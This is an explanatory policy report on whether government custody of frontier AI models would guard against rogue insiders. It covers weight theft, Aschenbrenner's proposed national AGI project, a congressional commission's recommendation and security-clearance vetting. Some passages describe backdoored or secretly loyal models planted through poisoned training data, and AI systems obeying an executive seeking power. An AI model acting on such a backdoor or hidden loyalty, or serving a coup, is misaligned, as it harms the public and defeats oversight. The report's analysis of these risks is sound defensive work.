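# State custody of frontier AI as a safeguard against rogue laboratory insiders

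## Insiders at AI laboratories and what state custody would mean

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies own their models, choose the staff who work on them and, for the most part, decide when to release them and to whom. In a debate that is mainly American, some writers and officials argue that a private company cannot guard such models against its own people, so the government should decide who may have access to them and for what purposes. State custody means this government control, regardless of who owns the company.

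Much of the worry concerns AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match humans across cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. These systems do not yet exist, or people dispute whether they do. But laboratories already treat some models as too dangerous for general sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find unknown software flaws and exploit them by itself. Anthropic's own staff had been using it since February.

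Those staff are insiders, people whose jobs give them legitimate access to a system, its secrets or the decisions about it. Some researchers now also use the word for AI models that act against their developers' wishes, as in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), but the custody argument is about people.

### What an insider can reach

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND wrote in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the system. A laboratory can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but it cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a copy on his own machines. A thief with some skill can also retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,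 developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the weights worth stealing for their monetary value alone. The report also states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing them. This is somewhat reassuring, but some thefts may have gone unnoticed or been kept quiet by the companies.

Training code and research methods are harder to secure than model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A later RAND report points out that the ideas behind the weights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen. A researcher who changes employers takes some of the laboratory's knowledge along, even without copying any files.

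Some employees can also use models that the public has not seen. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that some internal versions are "helpful-only", meaning they lack the safety filters of the public product. Laboratories need such versions for testing. An employee with permission to query one could ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon without having to steal anything. This matters less where the gap between internal and public models is small, because an insider then gains little from using the internal one.

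Insiders with access to the training process can tamper with a model, which is subtler than stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. A subverted model might behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or signs of a government codebase, and then write software with a hidden flaw. The most extreme form of subversion is a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to serve one person or group in everything the model does. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models are not yet capable enough to carry one out.

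Outsiders can do some of this too. Developers first train models on vast quantities of text, much of it from the public internet, where an outsider can plant poisoned documents in the hope that developers will use them. The later stage, post-training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour, mostly uses private data, and with a few exceptions only someone with inside access can tamper with it. That person can also read the filters that screen the data and write examples that will pass them. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, only 250 malicious documents were needed to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though these models were small by frontier standards and the experiment concerned the earlier stage of training. As an example of plain sabotage, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a Chinese press account of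 an intern who allegedly disrupted a company's model training by altering its code. The account is second-hand but technically plausible.

Finally, some insiders have the authority to decide which model to release and with what safeguards, which customers receive the strongest version, and which teams may work without the usual restrictions. An insider can misuse this authority by giving instructions that other people carry out, without breaking into or copying anything.

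### The lone employee, the foreign agent and the executive

People who might abuse these kinds of access differ in motive, in resources and above all in what would stop them.

The lone employee acts for private reasons, such as money, a grievance or a strong belief. For example, an engineer who maintains one of the company's post-training datasets might be passed over for promotion and come to believe that its leaders are reckless. Over a month, she could add a few hundred doctored examples so that the next coding model writes faulty password checks.

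The foreign agent acts for another state, by choice or under pressure. Imagine a researcher whose parents live in the country he left. An intelligence officer from that country contacts him and mentions them. For two years he does his job well and asks for nothing unusual. Then he uses tools built by the officer's service to copy the weights out in pieces too small to set off an alarm.

A rogue executive misuses the authority of leadership. For example, a chief executive might tell a small team that the company needs a special version of its best model for confidential strategy work. He exempts it from logging, which he has the authority to do, and uses it to plan how to outmanoeuvre his board and the officials who regulate him. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has published a much longer story of this kind. The story takes a power-hungry chief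 executive as its premise and leaves readers to judge how dubious that is, so it illustrates how such misuse could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

An ordinary precaution may stop one of these insiders but not another. A rule that two people must approve any change to a training dataset would probably stop the engineer, who has no accomplice. It would slow the researcher, whose foreign service might recruit a second person or steal a colleague's credentials. It would hardly hinder the chief executive, because both approvers work for him. Background checks, which can reveal debts, convictions and lies on an application, are similarly uneven. A researcher whom a foreign service approaches only after he is hired will have passed his check honestly, and the chief executive's record is very likely excellent. A long prison sentence may frighten the engineer, who expects to go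 on living where she lives, but the researcher may expect to leave the country, and the chief executive may believe, perhaps rightly, that he has committed no crime.

Conversely, an outside official with a veto over every deployment would be a serious obstacle to the chief executive but would not notice the engineer's dataset.

Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might catch them. They add that junior staff are also dangerous because they handle the data and the weights directly. Delaney and colleagues write of the agent that even "world-class personnel security cannot eliminate this risk". They also point to Anthropic's own risk report of February 2026, in which the company said its security standard at the time could not handle sophisticated insiders. This admission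 gives the custody argument some support because it shows that one leading laboratory had not solved the insider problem, but it does not show whether a government would.

### From regulation to ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* frames state control of AI in terms of custody of the models, authority over their release and the final right to decide, with formal seizure only as the extreme case. This framing is better than the term people often use, nationalisation, which suggests a single act of seizure. The possibilities can be ordered by degree of state control, and the right-hand column is the one that matters for insider risk.

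| Rung | What the government has | Who decides on access and use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Power to demand reports, tests and security measures | The company, within the rules |
| Contracts | The rights of a customer | The company, apart from what it has signed away |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | The company's managers, unless the government's shares carry control or a veto |
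| Joint venture | A part in running a shared programme | The government, if the founding agreement gives it the last word |
| Merged national project | Direction of one programme that combines several laboratories | The government |
| Full ownership | The company itself | The government, or managers who answer to it |

The lowest level of government control that counts as state custody is a joint venture in which officials have the final say on who can access the model and for what purpose. The next level is a national AGI project, a single government-directed programme to build AGI. Its advocates often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

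In 2026 the United States relied mostly on weaker forms of state control. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but, as Delaney and colleagues note, it sets no minimum standard for the plan. A 2026 federal executive order created a voluntary process for laboratories to show new models to the government for 30 days before release, and rejected licensing. Contracts give the government somewhat more control, but suppliers can limit how it uses their models, which led to a dispute early that year. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Department of War (the former Department of Defense) on condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department objected that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military uses, a dispute that would not have arisen if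 the government had custody of the models.

An equity stake is the form of state involvement most likely to be mistaken for control. In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9 percent of its common stock and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for the terms of a share purchase. It also reports that President Trump pointed to Intel as a possible model and said "I might" about taking stakes in the AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a government stake of 5 percent. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours such stakes on condition that they stay passive: a separate fund would hold the shares, the votes would be capped or suspended, and the government would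 gain no special power over what the models produce.

Such a stake would not stop the imaginary engineer's dataset, the researcher's copying or the chief executive's private model. It could even help a rogue executive. Kalash warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. However, the terms of a stake matter more than its size. A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, can give a government more say than a large block of ordinary stock.

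A government can also control a model without owning shares in the company that made it. In mid-2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify so broad a measure. The government held no stake in Anthropic, but it had a brief and limited form of custody because it decided who could use the model. The Cairo Review describes the process as improvised among cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled answer about who had the authority. The ladder is therefore only a rough guide. A licensing law is on the bottom rung, but it would amount to custody if officials approved every user and every use. A government that bought a laboratory outright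 but let the old managers set the access rules would have little custody despite its legal ownership.

### "Only governments can"

The case for going as far as custody rests on four claims.

1. Only a government can investigate people's finances, foreign ties and past conduct deeply enough to know whom to trust with a frontier model.
2. Only a government can threaten those who betray that trust with severe criminal punishment.
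3. Only a government can run counterintelligence, which means finding, watching and disrupting the spies of other states.
4. Only a democratic government has the standing to decide, on the public's behalf, what so powerful a system is for.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, relied on the last two in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that private laboratories could not withstand foreign espionage and that "random CEOs" should not be in command.

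All four claims support the same argument, that governments must hold the system because its safety requires something only governments can do. In this form, the argument has two weak points.

The first is the word "only", since companies may also be able to do X, or enough of it. They already restrict access, keep logs and check applicants' backgrounds. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the commercial checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against foreign recruitment and applicants with stolen identities. That finding concerns current practice and doesn't show what a company could do with more money and effort. Some of the shortfall has come from neglect. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that people at some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it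 at all". In the same article, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it nearly impossible for companies to guard against every insider without filming staff constantly or checking them each time they leave the building. Any employer would face that difficulty, including a government agency.

The second weak point is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Even if only governments can take certain measures against insiders, they may be able to take them for a company that keeps the system. The US government already grants security clearances, which make a person eligible for access to classified information, to employees of private defence contractors. *AI Security Priorities* proposes clearances or something similar for AI companies. Criminal law also applies to private companies' employees. Carlin says that regional FBI offices will brief AI developers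 on the insider threats they face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, but governments can share that intelligence without taking the models.

The fourth claim, which concerns who decides what a system is for, is harder to answer in this way. A government can vet staff, punish offenders and pursue spies on a company's behalf without taking custody, but deciding what a system is for is most of what custody consists of. A legislature can set limits by law and let the company decide within them, which may be enough, but a government cannot make the final decision and also leave it with the chief executive. The first three claims bear mainly on the lone employee and the foreign agent. The case for custody as a safeguard against the executive, who has passed every check and whose orders may all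 be lawful, depends almost entirely on the fourth.

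## Proposals for a government AGI project

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for AGI before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wide audience. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves, and in June 2024 he published his 165-page essay online. According to Fortune (2025), he had until then been known only in certain AI circles. Five months later, a body that advises Congress asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The two proposals have little in common beyond the name, and only Aschenbrenner's has much to do with insiders.

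### Aschenbrenner's forecast and his recommendation

In *The Project* Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be a weapon before it was a product, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks licensing schemes and safety standards address the wrong problem, because no government would let a start-up develop such a weapon. He predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

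Aschenbrenner expects the American government to neglect AI for a long time and then mobilise suddenly and clumsily, as it did with Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020, he recalls, American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 led to an advisory committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December. For AI, the trigger might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had been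 inside the leading laboratories.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that the military would employ the project's researchers directly, though he does not rule it out. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as AI companies made commitments to the White House in 2023. The laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, whose relations with the Pentagon would resemble those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information.

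Aschenbrenner's project would lie somewhere between a contract and a joint venture. A company like Boeing belongs to its shareholders and chooses its own managers. It can sell stealth fighters only to the government but civilian jets to anyone, and Aschenbrenner similarly expects the AI companies to return to civilian business once the most dangerous period has passed. He concedes in a footnote that the project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Whether the project counted as state custody would depend on who had final authority over the model, and he clearly wants that to be the government. He also wants more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had, since Congress and even the vice president did not know of it, and he suggests that the Senate should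 confirm the key officials.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls a government project "the only sane one" of the available options and says that, if it is coming anyway, it should come early, before foreign spies have taken the secrets. His forecast and his recommendation need different evidence. The history of Covid and the bomb bears on the forecast because it shows how the American government behaves when it is frightened. But a frightened government could take over AGI development and do it badly, so the forecast alone does not support state custody. The case for state custody depends on the recommendation, which rests on his judgment that the laboratories would be worse than the government. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

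### What he says about insiders

Insiders come into the argument in three places, and Aschenbrenner gives them very different weights.

The security case for a government AGI project in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is mainly about foreign agents. He thinks a private company probably could not protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. He believes adequate security would need help from American intelligence agencies, along with "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for classified information) and less freedom for researchers to leave. He writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to justify the project.

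Aschenbrenner finds it "quite plausible" that individual chief executives would have the power to stage a coup against the US government if private laboratories develop superintelligence. He adds in a footnote that a chief executive would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. People who try to seize power usually depend on many others to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. A leader with a staff of obedient AI systems would have fewer people to persuade. This argument assumes that the AI systems would obey him. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to be automating AI research by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to follow by 2030. His remedy is a government chain of command, which raises the question of democratic legitimacy.

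Aschenbrenner discusses the lone employee only in a parenthesis, where he writes that laboratories have an "utter lack of internal controls", so that random employees, "with zero vetting", could "go rogue unnoticed". He gives no example of an employee doing so. His remark has some value as testimony, because as a former employee he was in a position to know about one laboratory's controls, but it describes conditions in 2024. "Zero vetting" is also an exaggeration if it means that companies do not check applicants at all.

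Of these three worries, only the one about the chief executive requires the government to command the project. A government can impose vetting, monitoring and secure rooms on a contractor's staff, and Boeing's engineers on secret aircraft already work under these conditions. The model Aschenbrenner proposes would therefore deal with the foreign agent and the lone employee largely by contract.

### The dates so far

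Aschenbrenner expected AI to outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving around 2025 or 2026, and to generate more than $100 billion a year in revenue for large technology companies. He predicted that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027 and that the government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Within two months of Aschenbrenner's forecast, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed closer scrutiny. If AGI comes later than Aschenbrenner thought, the government project presumably will too.

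One of his triggers has occurred roughly when he predicted. The skill that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 is close to the autonomous hacking he had imagined. The government responded with a voluntary review process and a temporary restriction on one model, much milder measures than he had predicted. The laboratories remain separate, competing companies, and their researchers have not moved to a secure site.

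None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast, which has two more years to run, but he worded it so loosely that it may be hard to refute at all. "Some form of" government project could mean a merged laboratory in the desert, or just a few large defence contracts that left every company in charge of its own staff. With only the contracts, he could still claim to have been right, though the risk from insiders that worried him would be unchanged.

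*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the essay, disputes the analogy with the Manhattan Project. It argues that a state can guard a secret weapons programme when the weapon depends on one difficult process that rivals cannot reproduce. If AGI is instead a kind of "intelligence on tap", a general input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and knowledge, the government can protect its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies the intelligence. The paper argues that most military technologies are of this second kind. Armies depend on steel and computer chips, for example, but the American government protects its warships and missiles without running every steelworks and chip factory.

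This is a good objection to the claim of inevitability, but it weakens the argument about insiders less. The weights of a frontier model are a single object that is very expensive to produce and very cheap to copy. While the leading model is far ahead of the rest, its weights look rather like the supposedly missing hard step. Once several companies and countries have models of similar strength, guarding any one set of weights achieves much less.

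### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, released its annual report on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first and most prominent of the report's 32 recommendations was about AGI. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

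The Commission gave two inconsistent descriptions of AGI. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that equalled an ordinary professional at everything might meet the first description but would fail the second, which is closer to superintelligence. A programme meant to win a race to AGI would need to know which of the two it was trying to build. MeriTalk's article quotes the second phrase with "usurp" where the Commission's text now has "surpass".

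The Commission named two measures. The first would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally approves money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to start a five-year project that has only one customer. A multiyear contract commits the government for longer, so the company can borrow and build with more confidence.

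The second measure is a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. Under this system the government can rate an order DO or DX. A supplier must generally accept rated orders and fill them before ordinary commercial ones, with DX orders taking precedence over DO orders. If an AGI data centre placed a DX order with a manufacturer of electrical transformers that had a two-year waiting list, the manufacturer would have to serve it before a supermarket chain that had ordered earlier, and before most of its military customers.

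Both measures would make an AGI programme larger and faster, but neither would give the government a say over who works in a laboratory, who can copy the weights or what the finished model is for. In February 2025, Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also consisted of contracts with industry. DuPont, for example, did build and run the Manhattan Project's plutonium works at Hanford under contract, but the government owned the works and an army general directed the whole project. This gave the government a degree of control that the Commission did not ask for.

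### The evidence for a race

The Commission's recommendation to race implies that someone else is racing. Most of what it reported about AI concerns China's position in the industry, and by its own account the United States was ahead in most important areas. It cites an estimate that Chinese chip makers were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 percent of the world's cloud market, and the three largest Chinese providers had about 8 percent. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers in AI.

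The gap also showed signs of closing. In June 2024, some analysts judged that two Chinese models were roughly as good as GPT-4 by certain measures. Among the top-rated 2 percent of AI researchers, the share working in China rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022. Since 2017, the Chinese government has aimed to make the country a leader in AI by 2030. It has spent heavily on chips and data centres and is buying AI for its armed forces.

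This evidence makes a reasonable case that China wants to lead in AI and has been catching up in places. It does not show that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI, let alone that it had a programme that would warrant a Manhattan Project in response. In the chapter's long discussion of AI, the term AGI appears only in the recommendation itself. The chapter also contains small errors that should have been caught in a proposal for national mobilisation. The Commission refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model".

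The Commission also collected evidence that state direction of technology often works badly, at least in China. It describes the results of China's state support as mixed, with some large successes alongside the expected inefficiencies of central planning. It quotes researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who found that most of the Chinese government's investment funds fall short of their targets because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. An American programme might avoid these faults because it would pay competing private companies and leave them to do the work, but the Commission did not discuss this possibility.

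Kuiken defended the proposal to Axios on other grounds. He said that Americans should assume they might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently surprised many people in this way, so the point has some force. But it is an argument for acting before the evidence arrives, and it would support many other programmes too. When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese, but this preference leaves open whether anyone could control it.

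The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's discussion of AI does not mention laboratory employees as a danger, and its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) contains nothing about vetting them. The closest recommendation is the fifth, which would bar China-based investors from holding board seats or rights to inside information at American start-ups in strategic technologies. The Commission presents this partly as a protection against corporate espionage. It would close one route to a laboratory's secrets, but it would not stop a researcher recruited by a foreign service from continuing to work there.

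Congress did not take the idea up quickly. Axios reported in February 2025 that it was largely occupied with budget legislation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a different request, for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open models, repeats its earlier definition of AGI alongside the Chinese term "General AI", which means systems with broad abilities across many fields. The paper's main concern is that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and learning from the data, even if American controls on computing power succeed. If the competition depends on this industrial use of AI, winning a race to AGI would not settle it.

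*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which grew out of a year's work on how the government might set up and secure a national programme, gives insiders the prominence that the Commission did not. It says that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or other access inside them. If this is true, it would be a far better reason for custody than an undocumented race, but it would also make the project harder to start safely. A government that merged penetrated laboratories would bring in the agents with everyone else, unless it found them first.

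### Merging the laboratories

Most visions of a national project involve fewer laboratories. One reason is that competition discourages caution. Aschenbrenner observes that the leading companies may want to "spend some of our lead" on making a system safe, but a company that pauses alone may be overtaken. Another reason is that separate efforts use up scarce computing power. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, complained in 2024 that China was wasting resources on too many large language models. The same complaint could apply to any country where several companies train similar models.

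OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, long before Aschenbrenner wrote. The charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause does not mention governments, although it could cover a government project that qualified. It also leaves OpenAI's leaders to judge whether a rival's values are good enough and whether it is close enough to success. The clause would take effect only if the chief executive and his board chose to give up their own position, so it will not reassure people who distrust chief executives.

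In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the merger is compulsory. After China steals the weights of the leading company's model, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In one of the two endings, the president then uses the Defense Production Act to stop AGI work at the trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, which lets it slow down and work on safety while staying ahead of China. A committee of company executives and government officials, some of whom dream of ruling the world, takes charge of the systems. This leaves a handful of people in control of the only American system of its kind.

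A merger reduces some insider risks and increases others. A single site has fewer entry points to guard, and the best security staff can all work there. But an agent who gets in can learn everything, whereas before he might have learned only one of five companies' methods. Rivalry between laboratories also offers crude protection against a rogue executive. If he uses his best model to gain power, the government or the public might respond with models of similar strength from other companies. A merger removes that protection and relies instead on whoever supervises the project.

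### How the proposals compare

Some people want the government to go further than a joint venture. Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. The equity stakes under discussion in June 2026 are much more modest, since they would usually leave the managers in charge.

| Proposal | Who owns the laboratories | Who commands | Who is vetted | Are insiders the reason? |
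|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | Mostly private shareholders, perhaps through a joint venture with the government | The government | The core researchers, severely | In part: spies first, then chief executives, with employees in an aside |
| The Commission's programme (2024) | The companies' present owners | Left to the executive branch | Not discussed | No, the reason is competition with China |
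| OpenAI's charter clause (2018) | The owners of the rival project and of OpenAI | Settled case by case | Not discussed | No, the reason is to avoid a hurried race |
| Forced consolidation in *AI 2027* (2025) | The leading company's shareholders | A committee of executives and officials | The company's staff, under tighter government security | In part, after China steals a model |
| Equity stakes (2026) | Private shareholders and the government | The companies' managers | Nobody new | No |

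As the third and fourth columns show, only Aschenbrenner combines government command with severe vetting and gives insiders as a large part of the reason. The Commission and the advocates of equity stakes want the state to be more involved in AI, but an engineer with a grudge could tamper with a training dataset under either of their schemes. Supporters of state custody as a safeguard against insiders therefore cannot simply count them as allies.

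### Would a national project invite sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, contains the best-known objection to a national project. They argue that other states would try to stop a country from building a system that could give it lasting dominance. A rival would lose if the project succeeded, and might also lose if the builders lost control of the system, because the harm might cross borders, so it would have good reason to act before the project was finished. A huge secret facility in the desert would be hard to hide, and its purpose would be obvious. The rival could begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, if these failed, physically attack data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy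 with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Supporters of a project can reply that the targets already exist. Private companies are building enormous data centres in known locations, and a rival that feared American superintelligence could attack them today. A private operator is also less able to defend itself against another state. Aschenbrenner himself lists protecting data centres from sabotage or "outright attack" among the reasons for government involvement. To reduce the motive for an attack, he also proposes that the United States offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His model is the bargain under which countries without nuclear weapons received help with nuclear energy.

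The reply is persuasive about the buildings but less so about intentions. A company that sells its models abroad may alarm a foreign government, but its purpose is at least partly commercial, and foreign customers benefit from its products. A programme that Congress founded to win a race would be much harder to interpret as harmless. Aschenbrenner's offer might make it seem less threatening, but he also wants the United States to beat the authoritarian powers first and enforce the bargain afterwards. The Chinese government would have to trust the winner to keep its promise. The Commission, which spoke openly of racing, made no such offer in its recommendation.

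The objection also matters for the choice between public and private custody because the easiest way to sabotage a project is often through somebody who already works at the site. An insider can corrupt a training run without breaching a firewall or starting a war. If a national project frightened China more than a private laboratory does, Chinese intelligence would have a stronger reason to recruit from its staff. Government vetting would then have to be enough better than a company's to offset the extra recruitment effort.

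## Vetting the people with access

The first of the four claims is that only a government can vet people well enough to trust them with a frontier model. This is partly true, because the law lets government investigators see records and use methods that private employers cannot. There is much less evidence that these investigations identify the people who later go rogue.

### How the government grants a Top Secret clearance

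Top Secret is the highest of the three levels of classified information. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them for a job that requires one. Candidates fill in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which runs to more than a hundred pages. They must list their homes and jobs over the past ten years, their relatives and close contacts abroad, and their foreign travel, debts, arrests and drug use. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime. The government is slowly introducing a simpler form. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the officials who oversee vetting, counts only about 300 completed copies of it between April and June.

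The applicant also gives up some privacy. *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995), an executive order, requires him to let investigators see his bank records, credit reports and commercial records of his foreign travel. His consent lasts as long as his access does, and for three years afterwards. Investigators may use it only on certain grounds, such as heavy debts, unexplained wealth or credible signs that he is leaking secrets. Agencies may also ask the Treasury to search its databases of large cash transactions, foreign bank accounts and suspected money laundering. For some very sensitive work, such as codes and nuclear weapons design, he must also disclose the finances of his spouse and dependent children.

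The field investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this work, checks the applicant's answers against police, court, school and employment records. Its investigators also question him and people who know him. A former CIA official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that these people may include employers, neighbours, friends and family. The official's own clearance took about six months.

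A trained official, the adjudicator, then judges the file against the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information, among other things. The adjudicator weighs the whole person instead of adding up points, so an old offence that the applicant admitted counts for less than a recent one that he hid. Any remaining doubt counts against him. For the imaginary researcher with parents in another country, the adjudicator would consider how close he is to them and whether that country's spies are known to target Americans. He might still receive a clearance if his ties to the United States were strong enough, but the government would at least already know about his parents if a foreign intelligence officer approached him.

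Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test. A machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and an examiner looks for reactions that might indicate a lie. The guidelines forbid officials to reject anyone solely on the examiner's reading of the chart. This is sensible, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. The test may be more useful for getting confessions, because applicants who believe the machine works sometimes admit things that no investigator had found.

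The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. DCSA ended most of these reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking official and commercial records for signs of trouble. Cleared staff must also report certain foreign contacts and travel under a directive in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance*. Continuous vetting can reveal within days an arrest or a sudden debt that the old system might have missed for years. But someone has to read the alerts, which rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025. An employee who quietly comes to believe that his laboratory is dangerous, or that another country deserves its secrets, creates no record for a computer to check.

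### What a private employer may do

An American company may check an applicant's criminal record, confirm their degrees, call their former managers, read their public posts and hire a private investigator. Federal law limits how much further it can go.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff. A company that has suffered a theft may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a polygraph test, but may not dismiss the employee on the result alone. The Act does not apply to government employers, and it allows several federal agencies to test their contractors' employees. The government could therefore lawfully test an OpenAI engineer working on a classified contract, but OpenAI could not require the same test as a condition of employment.

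The rules on background reports are looser. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report on an applicant from an outside firm must first tell him in writing and get his written permission. Before rejecting him because of the report, the employer must give him a copy so that he can dispute errors. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, allows employers to use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. A laboratory that follows these procedures can learn a good deal about an applicant's debts but much less about his income, because credit reports show loans and missed payments, not unexplained deposits. Such deposits matter more for catching a paid agent, so the government's access to bank and Treasury records gives it an advantage.

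The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. People on temporary work visas do not have the same protection. An employer may hire only citizens where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Companies generally may not reject applicants because of their national origin either, so asking where an applicant's parents live can lead to a lawsuit. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had said that export law required this. The department dropped the case in 2025.

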